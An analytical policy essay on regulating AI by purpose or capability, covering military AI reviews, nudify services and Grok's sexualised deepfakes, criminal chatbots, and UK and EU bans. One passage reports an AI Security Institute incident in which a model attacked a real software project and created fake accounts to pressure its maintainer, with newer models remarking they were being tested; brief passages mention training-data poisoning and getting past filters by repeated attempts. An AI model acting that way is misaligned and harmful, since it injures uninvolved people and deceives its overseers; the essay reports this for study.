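In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) survey the many systems that people call military AI. They argue that nobody should try to approve or condemn AI as such, because each system has its own uses and problems. One example is GAMECHANGER, which uses a language model to help Pentagon staff search the department's policies. A bad search result there creates quite different problems from a false match in a system that nominates targets. They add that people can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter more.

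This is good advice for reviewers, but some faults are in the model itself and are carried into every system that uses it. Wood and colleagues cite research suggesting that as few as 250 poisoned items in the training data can compromise a language model. If one office uses a compromised model to search policies and another uses it to summarise intelligence, separate teams could each approve their own system without finding the shared fault. It would make sense to test the model once for such faults and then review each military use separately.

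Updates create a similar problem. The ICRC says that a state must repeat its review if a modification changes a weapon's function or effects. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service, while Buchan thinks that only material changes require a new review. A company may replace a general model several times a year, and the version number doesn't show whether the model's advice about targets has changed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticize the American directive on autonomous weapons for not defining which updates are "substantial" enough to need checking again. A state could run every new version on the same set of past targeting problems and repeat the legal review if the recommendations differ by more than an agreed amount.

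### Companies that publish models

Article 36 requires states to carry out weapons reviews, so a company that releases a general model doesn't have to, even if it knows that armies will probably use the model. A company that makes missiles doesn't have to either, although states that buy the missiles usually do if they are bound by the protocol.

A government may have to review what its companies sell. Buchan argues that a government begins to "study" a private company's weapon, and so becomes subject to Article 36, when it examines the weapon for an export licence or to meet some other legal obligation. He also thinks that states must stop companies on their territory from developing or supplying weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. Both arguments are much stronger for missiles than for general models. A government may never examine a language model that a company can publish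 without a licence, and a language model clearly has lawful uses.

The duty then arises only when a state party considers the model for military use. EleutherAI had no duty to review the language model that Palantir later used to demonstrate a battlefield assistant. A state party that wanted to acquire the assistant would have to review it and could not rely on assurances from either organisation. The state might still need their help, because they know more about the training data and the tests than any government lawyer. A government can require that help in a contract with Palantir, but it has no contract with the publisher of a model that its engineers downloaded.

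An armed group that downloads the same model has no duty under Article 36 either, though the ban on attacking civilians still applies to its fighters.

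## Recorded harms from purpose-built and general systems

A weapons reviewer has to estimate what a system will do before anyone uses it, but with image generators we can look at what has already happened. Both purpose-built and general systems have produced non-consensual intimate images in large numbers, and researchers have tried to count them. The totals for Generators A and B, 10,000 abusive images each, were hypothetical. Real totals are much harder to establish, and people who call one system "more harmful" than another may be using different measures.

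### Three measures of harm

Suppose A has 2,000 customers, who make five abusive images each. B has a million users, and 2,000 of them make all of its 10,000 abusive images.

| Measure | A | B | B with ten times the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total abusive images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Abusive images per user | 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Harmful share of all images | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If B becomes ten times as popular and nobody's habits change, it does ten times as much harm as A and still looks far better on the other two measures. A charity that helps victims needs to know the total harm to decide how many staff to hire. A regulator thinking of closing a service needs the harmful share, because it shows how much innocent use would also be lost. Harm per user is the least stable measure, because it depends on who counts as a user. Counting only the people who abuse each tool gives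 five images per user for both A and B.

### Nudify services

Traynor, Redmiles and Kohno (2024) did an early systematic study of these services, covering 20 popular websites. Before these services existed, making a convincing fake usually took some skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) contrasts earlier communities, which relied on face-swap programs that only experienced users could run, with paid sites that now do everything from digitally undressing people to placing them in sexual positions.

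The largest count comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). The institute searched the open web in March 2026 and found 181 sites where someone could upload a photograph of a real person and get back a sexualised image or video. Together the sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026, and the most popular had over 9 million. Of the 163 sites that seemed reachable from the United Kingdom, two checked that users were adults.

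Most of the sites give away one to five images and then sell credits, often at 10 to 50 cents per image, or subscriptions at $10 to $20 a month. They advertise mostly to men and promise to undress "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends". Many show the logos of ordinary payment cards but pass the money through cryptocurrency companies, which makes it harder for banks to notice what the payments are for.

Large technology companies provide nudifying sites with hosting, sign-in, visitors and advertising. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites in Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, and 53 let people sign in with a Google account. Social media sent the ten busiest sites in the 2026 study 5.8 million visits in three months, or 3.6% of their total, with YouTube sending the most. Meta ran at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudifying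 tools in a period starting on 10 September 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025).

Sellers don't always disclose a system's purpose. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* describes a face-swapping app that Google's store rated as suitable for everyone. Its advertisements on Meta put a famous actress's face on a woman in a sexual scene. People would have grouped the app with B based on its store listing, but with A based on its advertisements. Google removed the app after Indicator got in touch.

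This mixture also affects the figures. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted face-swap tools, general photo and video editors without adequate safeguards, and clothes-changing tools of the kind fashion businesses use. The regretful seller's product therefore has real counterparts, and some of them may be among the 181. Most of the tools were promoted mainly for undressing people, but the 40.1 million visitors include an unknown number who went to a general editor for ordinary reasons.

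Two studies report very different traffic, probably because their lists contain different kinds of site. Indicator's ten leading nudifiers had a little over 10 million visits in October 2025. The ten busiest sites in the 2026 study had 161 million visits from December to February, or about 54 million a month. Growth alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in so short a time, since Indicator had measured growth of only 4% over the previous six months.

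Growth since 2023 is also hard to judge. The research company Graphika found 34 providers that year, which together had 24 million unique visitors in one month. The later figure is two thirds higher, but it covers more than five times as many sites, so part of the increase could come from a wider search. Adding up each site's visitors also counts a person once for every site they visit.

None of these studies counted images. A visitor may make 50 fake nudes or look at the price and leave.

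### What Grok did

Grok is a general chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions, writes code and makes pictures. People can use it through its own app and website, through a chat feature inside the social network X, or by mentioning @Grok in a public conversation on X. When someone requests a picture by mentioning @Grok, the account posts it where everyone in the conversation can see it.

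According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the @Grok account began making images in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. In July xAI installed a model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. Within days, users were getting Grok to undress women and children. The companies say they found out on 28 December.

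On 31 December, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok. According to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The button was already there for most of the earlier period, so it can't have caused the fourteenfold rise by itself, and publicity probably caused much of it.

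xAI and X told the Canadian commissioner that they had never intended to generate sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. xAI had, however, given Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, as TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* (2026) notes. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the missing safeguards were no accident, and that the company removed them or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Even if she is right, that describes a general system whose maker tolerated abuse to get attention, which is some way from a tool built for abuse. Grok has a great many other uses and would keep them if it could no longer undress anyone.

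### How people counted the images

Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images that @Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content. The journalists also checked a selection by eye. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million over the nine days, probably contained sexualised images of women.

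The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and counted men and children too. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. It applied that share to an estimated 4.6 million images to get a total of about 3 million sexualised images.

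In *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics examined another 20,000 images from the last week of December and New Year's Day and found that 53% showed somebody in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini. The researcher Genevieve Oh watched Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

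| Count | Images examined | Share sexualised | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | At least 41% (women only) | 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, random | 65% | 3 million in 11 days |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, not exhaustive | 53% in minimal clothing | No estimate |
| Oh | 24 hours of posts | 85% | 6,700 an hour |

Oh's hourly figure comes to about 160,000 images a day and the New York Times estimate to 200,000, which is reassuringly close given their different methods. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives a much lower figure of roughly one image a minute on 31 December. The detection company Copyleaks made that estimate, which it called conservative, using only the stream of images it had observed.

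The counts are harder to interpret. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million sexualized images includes swimwear, so not all of them are fake nudes. The Center also didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out. Some users, like Musk, put themselves in bikinis. But Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning @Grok were under another person's post. That figure covers every kind of request, but it makes it hard to believe that most of the people Grok undressed had consented.

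The harm to children is grave, but its scale is uncertain. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Chance variation in a sample of that size gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes about age. Vergnolle writes that Grok made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats a middle estimate as a minimum and assumes that every sexualised picture, including pictures of children in swimwear, meets the legal definition.

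### What X changed and what regulators found

On 8 January X restricted image generation through the @Grok account to paying users, and xAI began blocking requests for sexualised deepfakes there. The companies say they extended the blocks to Grok's other versions on 14 January. X also said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever doing so is illegal. SWGfL's *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal* objects that this protection came only after the abuse.

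The changes had a visible effect on X. Bouchaud's group found people in minimal clothing in close to 10% of the images it sampled on 13 and 14 January. Users kept asking Grok to alter women's clothes or appearance, in more than 33,000 posts in February and 15,000 in March, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that the account seemed to have stopped complying.

Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that people could still use Grok's app and website to generate sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also said the app was reportedly still undressing real people. Reuters found that Grok kept making sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

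Investigations opened in several countries within weeks. Andrews's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK nonconsensual explicit deepfake ban* lists inquiries or official warnings in Britain, Canada, Brazil, Hong Kong and California. By early December 2026, the investigations had reached fewer conclusions than one might expect.

In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that xAI and X had broken the country's privacy law by using people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. The companies argued that users were responsible for what they asked Grok to make, but the commissioner replied that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as a business. The commissioner accepted that they had a legitimate interest in offering an image generator, but found that they could have built a safer one at comparable cost and with comparable benefits. This is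 almost exactly the complaint against B's maker, and the commissioner upheld it despite the companies' innocent purpose.

The commissioner also found that the companies had not adequately anticipated the risks. xAI's privacy risk assessment had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk and had not considered that large numbers of people might try to generate them. The companies disputed the findings and declined to suspend the image tool, though they agreed to annual outside audits and other measures. The commissioner left the case unresolved because the companies had not shown that the new safeguards worked.

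Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had made no finding. It opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January and was still gathering evidence in October, when it narrowed the investigation to X's duties over illegal content. The investigation covers X but not the separate Grok app. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that this is because Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover the kind of image-making the app does. The European Commission's inquiry was also undecided on 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under European law had assessed Grok. Britain and the European Union both adopted new rules on nudification before either inquiry had reached a decision.

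### Which kind did more

Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the New York Times that earlier nudifying tools had never had Grok's distribution or ease of use. Grok, a general system, may have done more harm in January than all the dedicated services together, but the published figures can't show this because they count images for Grok and visitors for the dedicated services.

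The number of images made on the 181 sites can only be roughly estimated. If visitors arrived at a steady rate, the sites had about 12 million in any nine days. If 15% of them made one image each, the sites would have matched the 1.8 million sexualised images of women that @Grok posted in nine days. If only 5% did, that would have taken about 27 days. Both rates are plausible, and the sites operate all year.

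Images from the two sources may also differ in how much damage they do. Nudify sites usually produce full nudity, while many of Grok's pictures showed underwear or swimwear. But a nudify customer may keep the picture to himself, whereas @Grok posted its pictures in public, often directly below the woman's own photograph. Users sometimes requested them in order to humiliate her. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that comments under women's pictures often formed threads of increasingly vulgar requests.

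Harm per user depends almost entirely on which users are counted. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly Grok users at the end of 2025, or roughly one sexualised image of a woman for every 46 users. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 people. If 53% of those images were sexualised, these people averaged 1.25 each, and probably more, since the sample missed much of what they asked for. The second rate is nearly 60 times the first, though both cover the same system in roughly the same weeks.

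The harmful share also depends on which uses are counted. More than half of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed people in minimal clothing, and at least a quarter of all mentions of @Grok were requests for images. If each request produced one image, about 13% of all mentions led to such an image. Including people who used the app for other tasks, such as writing emails, would lower the share much further.

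Researchers also find some kinds of abuse more easily than others. They could count @Grok's pictures because the account posted them in public. When the Canadian commissioner asked xAI how many abusive images its separate app had made, the company said it had no reliable way of knowing. X told the commissioner that its changes had cut violations by about half, but didn't give the original number. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that X blocked his organisation's research into sexual AI images on the network. Nudify sites also make their pictures in private, so both kinds of system have a large uncounted total, and nobody knows which is larger.

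The most awkward gap concerns what to count as a separate system. A typical nudify site is a simple page in front of another developer's general image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) treats apps as interfaces to generative models and places the two at different points in one supply chain. A fake nude from such a site is a harm from both a purpose-built service and a general model, so adding a count of harms by service to a count by model would include it twice.

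### Chatbots sold to criminals

Purpose-built and general systems also overlap in text generation. Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have advertised chatbots for writing fraudulent emails and malicious software. The best known is WormGPT, whose seller reportedly built it on a free model from EleutherAI. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks reported that two later products using the WormGPT name ran on Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. The sellers had given these general models new instructions and offered them for sale under a new name.

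Criminals have also used mainstream assistants. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code, its programming assistant, to help steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. If a general assistant is more capable than anything on the criminal forums, a small number of people abusing it may do more damage than all the customers of a weak criminal chatbot. If a criminal chatbot's malicious software never works, the chatbot does almost no damage in total, even though nearly all the requests it receives are harmful.

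There is less evidence here than for images, and more of it concerns mainstream products. Anthropic searches its records of Claude use for crime and publishes some of what it finds, while WormGPT's sellers publish advertisements but no such findings. A long list of incidents involving a mainstream assistant may therefore mean that many criminals use it or that its maker looks harder for crime. No published figures give the number of crimes per user for either kind of system.

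### Harm that nobody wanted

Somebody wanted the harmful result in all of these cases, but apparently nobody did in a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a general model from Anthropic, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

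The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how it replayed the situation to find out what had gone wrong. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person, although it often judged such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic's assessment, published the same month, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

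No one could have predicted this from the system's designed purpose, in any of the four senses. Anthropic didn't want its model to attack strangers' software and didn't advertise it for that, and the testers didn't want it to either. The abilities involved have many harmless uses, such as fixing code and opening accounts. A regulator who sorted systems by purpose would have put this one with B and every other general assistant, and learned nothing about the risk.

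It is still a single incident in unusual conditions, and people noticed it because they were studying the model closely, so it can't show how often such things happen. A count of harms based on complaints or police reports would probably miss similar behaviour elsewhere, particularly if the user never found out.

### How far purpose predicts harm

The image figures suggest that a narrow purpose predicts the harmful share of a system's output better than a general one does. If someone builds and markets a service for undressing women, most of what it makes will almost certainly be abusive. Nobody has published a random sample of such a service's output to prove this, but the advertising, the prices and the lack of other features all support it. For @Grok, which has a general purpose, more than half of the images in one period were sexualised, and the figure fell to about a tenth within two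 weeks. Grok's stated purpose did not change, so the safeguards, the publicity and the rules on who could use it must account for most of the fall.

A system's purpose is a poor guide to the total harm it causes. Most of the 181 sites offered much the same thing, but the busiest had over 9 million visitors a month while the other 180 averaged about 170,000. @Grok produced fourteen times as many images in one nine-day period as in the previous one, although it was still the same kind of product.

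Grok is also unrepresentative of general systems, because people studied it after it had gone badly wrong. A fair comparison would need random samples of images from several general-purpose generators and several nudify services, along with the number of users and total output of each. Only the companies could supply most of that data, and xAI says it doesn't have a reliable count for its own app.

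## Statutes that ban by purpose and what they now add

Legislators rarely have good counts of harm when they write a ban, so they have often defined forbidden tools by their purpose. A purpose-based rule applies to a system because of what someone makes or supplies it for, while a capability-based rule applies because of what the system can do, whatever its maker wanted. Bans on nudifying tools took effect in the UK and the European Union in 2026. Both define the forbidden tools by purpose, and the European ban adds a separate test for general systems.

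### Bugs, digital locks and hacking tools

In 1968 the US Congress made it a crime to make, sell or possess certain eavesdropping devices. The device's design must make it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications, and the person must know this or have reason to know it. The Senate committee's examples included a transmitter hidden in a martini olive. The committee said a device would not be illegal merely because it was small or someone could adapt it for eavesdropping.

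The same statute bans advertising any device, even an ordinary one, for secret interception. In 2014 Hammad Akbar pleaded guilty to selling and advertising StealthGenie, an app that secretly monitored calls and messages on another person's phone, and a court fined him $500,000. Prosecutors cited a business plan in which most of the expected sales were to people who suspected their partners of cheating.

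The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) bans tools for breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. A tool is illegal if any one of three things is true:

- Its maker "primarily designed" it to break the locks.
- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from breaking them.
- Its seller knowingly markets it for breaking them.

A seller who words his advertisements carefully can therefore still break the law because of the tool's design or its lack of other uses.

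The first big case under the DMCA concerned DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. Film studios sued a magazine publisher who had posted it online. The defence argued that the program's authors only wanted to watch DVDs on computers running Linux, which had no licensed player. In 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled for the studios, holding that DeCSS was designed to break the encryption and that its authors' reasons for breaking it didn't matter. The same reasoning would apply to A's seller if he said he designed his undressing tool to earn a living.

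Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires states to criminalise making or supplying a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers. The supplier must also intend someone to use it for such an offence. The article exempts people who use the same programs for authorised testing.

According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought that prosecutors would hardly ever be able to prove this. They also rejected covering every tool and relying on the supplier's intent alone. They compromised on "primarily", which they expected to exclude most tools with both lawful and criminal uses.

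### Why drafters choose purpose, and how sellers get around it

People who protect computers need many of the same programs as people who attack them. When Germany adopted its version of the hacking-tool offence, people who used such programs in security work and teaching complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The court dismissed their complaints in 2009 because it didn't think the offence covered what they did. The developer had to have made the program for crime, not just made one suitable for it, and that aim had to show outwardly, for example in the program itself or in its advertising.

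A ban based on capability would have covered these people's programs. It would also cover generator B, because it can draw bodies, which illustrators need it to do.

The weakness of a purpose-based rule is that sellers can change what a product appears to be for. They can relabel it, as spyware sellers have done by advertising to worried parents instead of jealous partners. They can also add a lawful feature. Suppose A's seller adds a free tool for removing red-eye, and people use it on 15,000 photographs. A still makes 10,000 abusive images, but they are now 40% of its output instead of all of it. If a statute covered only products used mainly for abuse, the seller could argue that A no longer qualified.

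The DMCA covers any "component, or part thereof", so a court can separately consider an added feature such as the undressing button, as the judge did with NVIDIA's scripts.

### Section 99 of the British Act

In January 2026, British ministers told Parliament that their promised ban on nudification tools would cover only apps whose primary purpose was nudification. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, called this a significant loophole, because a service could put nudification among other tools and claim it was just one feature. The offence that Parliament enacted does not include the word "primary".

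Since 29 June, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". Such images look like intimate photographs or films of an adult but are at least partly fake. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so a website counts even if its customers download nothing. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

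Unlike most of the older laws, section 99 does not require the prosecution to prove anything about the defendant's intention or knowledge. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant made or supplied the thing, and that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was for use as a generator. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026), which assesses the offence against human rights law, describes it as one of strict liability. It therefore doesn't help A's seller to say that he wanted only money. He also can't escape liability by calling A a "photo editor", because jurors can look at the button, the price list and the customers.

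The regretful seller, who built his tool for clothing shops, is probably guilty too. He didn't make it to undress people, but the offence also covers supplying it for that use, and he keeps selling it knowing that all his customers use it that way.

The defendant can avoid conviction by proving that he took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the generator to make intimate images without consent. The burden of proof is on him because, according to the Home Office and Ministry of Justice, he knows what he did and can show it. Consent matters only to this defence. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) states that the offence covers all intimate image generators, whether or not the images are consensual. So a company whose tool makes nudes only of customers who verify that they are the person pictured would still be supplying a generator and would have to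 rely on the defence.

It is much less clear how section 99 applies to B. The Act's phrase is "for use as", which requires more than the ability to generate these images. A knife, for example, can kill without anyone having supplied it for use as a murder weapon. A reasonable person who knew that 99.9% of B's images were harmless would probably not think that its maker supplied it for undressing people. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the offence more broadly, as covering any tool that "can" generate these images. If that were right, B's maker would need the defence from its first day in business.

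The maker is still at risk from the phrase "all the circumstances", which could cover thousands of complaints that the company read and ignored, or advertisements hinting that the tool has few limits. Because Parliament left out the word "primary", a product can have several uses and still be for undressing people. Perhaps the fairest reading is that neglect alone doesn't turn a general tool into a generator, but neglect combined with suggestive advertising might. If a court did treat B as a generator, its maker would lose, because a company that saved $90,000 by leaving out effective safeguards can't show that it took all reasonable steps.

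Under the Act, a director who consents to the offence or connives at it is also guilty. A hosting company isn't liable for a generator that a customer stored on its servers if it didn't know the generator was there and removes it promptly after finding out. Hosts therefore have a reason to act on complaints. American service providers largely lost that reason in copyright law after the Cox decision. The offence covers British citizens and companies that act abroad, but the Act may be hard to enforce against a foreign seller with no staff or money in Britain.

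### Section 72 and images of child abuse

Section 72 creates a separate, harsher offence for generators of child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years, possession is enough to commit it, and there is no defence of taking reasonable steps. People accused of possessing or supplying a generator have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.

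Parliament also worded section 72 differently. A person commits an offence under it by supplying something "made or adapted for use" in creating such images. The offence therefore depends on what somebody made or adapted the thing for, rather than on what the defendant supplies it for, as in section 99. This could matter when people start buying a general tool for abuse. Someone who sold an unmodified copy of B to people he knew wanted abuse images might not commit the section 72 offence, although he could be guilty of helping them commit other crimes. If section 99 had used section 72's wording, the regretful seller would have had a much better defence.

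Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* was not in force when the Act became law, and the official text still marked it as prospective on 25 August. Making the images themselves was already a crime.

Critics in the House of Lords said this offence was too narrow. Lord Clement-Jones complained that the bill banned models "specifically designed" for abuse images but did not address general ones that people could easily manipulate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment that would have made online services assess the risk that people would use them to create such images. Companies would have had to report any risk within two working days and agree on steps to reduce it within 14 days, according to Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026). Some could have faced penalties of £18 million or 10% of their worldwide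 revenue, whichever was greater.

The government preferred to let companies test their models without risking prosecution. The Act lets ministers authorise organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing what models can do, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Kidron objected that this was "permission, not obligation". Lord Pannick, a barrister, argued that a legal duty to assess the risk would also help parents who sued for damages.

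Kidron said a minister had earlier called such a duty an "unmanageable and unnecessary" burden. The minister had a point about its breadth, since the amendment applied to every provider of an online service, even a bakery that takes orders through its website. But that was a reason to narrow the amendment rather than reject it, and Kidron had said she was willing to look at the drafting. Solicitor News reported that the Lords voted it down. A company therefore doesn't commit the section 72 offence merely by neglecting to test a general model, though other laws may apply.

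### The European ban and its two limbs

The European Union's ban is part of Regulation 2026/1744, a law whose main aim was to simplify and postpone parts of the AI Act. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both added one in March 2026. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

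The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Point (ba) does not cover pictures of people in underwear or swimwear that reveal no intimate parts, so many of the images Grok posted in January would fall outside it.

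The new paragraph 1a limits both points. Mayer Brown (2026) divides the result into three cases, two for companies that supply systems and one for companies that use them.

Under the **purpose limb**, nobody may supply a system if its intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. Under the **safeguards limb**, a company may not supply any other system if two things are true:

1. The system's design, training, abilities or features make the prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
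2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The ban on use applies only to a deployer who uses a system for the purpose of making the material. An illustrator may therefore keep using B to draw landscapes even if its maker has neglected the safeguards. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity, so a man at home who uses a system to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph does not break this rule, and his conduct is left to criminal law.

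Unlike the British offence, the purpose limb is vulnerable to a seller who redescribes his product, which is easily done. The AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. That is close to declared purpose. If A's seller rewrites all his documents to describe a photo editor, a regulator may struggle to prove the purpose limb. The safeguards limb covers him anyway, because A still undresses anyone in a photo on request and has no safeguards to prevent it.

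If the safeguards limb covers both generators, the purpose limb mainly saves regulators work. When a seller openly advertises undressing, a regulator doesn't need engineers to measure how often the tool succeeds or to compare its filters with the best available. Sellers of tools for making intimate images can still comply with the law by ensuring consent. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, calls for reliable means of collecting and demonstrating that consent.

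The hardest phrase to apply in the safeguards limb is "reliably prevent". B's safeguards stop 90% of its abusive images, but 1,000 still get through. According to the same recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. B would probably pass if 90% was the best anyone could do. If competitors reached 99%, a rate that would leave B with only 100 abusive images, B's current safeguards might no longer be adequate.

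Persistent users can also get past a filter that usually works. If each forbidden request has an independent one-in-ten chance of succeeding, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one fake nude. An inspector who made a single request would probably conclude that the system was safe. B's maker therefore needs to detect repeated attempts and block the account. The recital lists abuse detection among the possible safeguards.

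In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights and eight other campaign groups argue that a company should not be liable simply because somebody can manipulate its general-purpose system. They also expect companies to filter too much, harming sex workers and restricting sexual health information and lawful adult material. The requirement that an outcome be reproducible answers part of this objection. An outcome is hardly reproducible if an expert spends a week finding a trick that works once, but it is if the trick works for anyone who copies it from a forum, and the maker should then have to fix it.

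The concern about overfiltering is harder to answer. The regulation sets fines for failing to protect people, but none for refusing a nurse who needs a diagram of a breast examination. Its exclusions for medical images and for nudes of people who don't exist protect companies that offer such pictures but don't require any company to offer them, so a cautious one will refuse.

It is too early to know how strictly authorities will apply any of this. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, published the day the ban took effect, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifying apps off their services. Its guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

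### The two generators under both laws

The table assumes that the images are realistic enough, and intimate enough, to fall under both laws.

| System | Section 99 (UK) | Article 5 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Offence | Unlawful because of its purpose |
| A, renamed a photo editor | Offence | Unlawful because it lacks safeguards |
| A with reliable consent checks | Defence available | Lawful |
| The regretful seller's tool | Probably an offence | Unlawful because it lacks safeguards |
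| B without safeguards | Probably no offence | Unlawful because it lacks safeguards |
| B with safeguards | Probably no offence | Lawful if the safeguards are adequate |

The important difference is in the fifth row. If both laws worked perfectly and nobody switched generators, Section 99 would remove A's 10,000 abusive images and leave B's 10,000, while the European ban would remove A's and reduce B's to 1,000.

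The difference between the two bans grows if A's customers switch to B. If they all switched and asked for just as many fake nudes, section 99 would have prevented nothing, because B would now make 20,000. Under the European ban, B's safeguards would stop 18,000 of them. In practice, some customers would give up or find a foreign site instead. But a ban that covers only purpose-built tools works less well when people can easily switch to a general tool without safeguards.

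An advantage of Section 99 is that it carries a prison sentence, which may deter someone running a website from home more than a fine they can't pay. Other British laws, including the Online Safety Act, also apply to B, so the table doesn't show all the legal risks its maker faces.

### Purpose and computing power in the AI Act

The AI Act uses intended purpose to regulate much more than nudifying tools. Many of its rules apply to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk because it is intended for a listed use, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or judging whether people can repay loans. The same language model can be part of a high-risk system when an employer's software uses it to rank applicants, and part of an ordinary one when it rewrites the job advertisement. This distinction is sensible because ranking applicants, unlike rewriting the advertisement, can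 deprive someone of a job.

Companies do much of the classifying themselves. A company can decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk. It must then register the system publicly, but EDRi points out that the entry no longer has to give the company's reasons. Under the 2026 changes, software that only improves things like efficiency or convenience also does not count as a product's safety component. EDRi fears that companies will describe risky software in those terms. The legislators partly addressed this, since a component still counts if its failure would endanger people, whatever the company calls it.

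The 2026 regulation postponed these rules' main duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys.

The AI Act had to treat general-purpose models differently because a model with thousands of uses has no single intended purpose. It imposes some duties, such as documentation, on nearly all companies that supply them. If a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, the company must also test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

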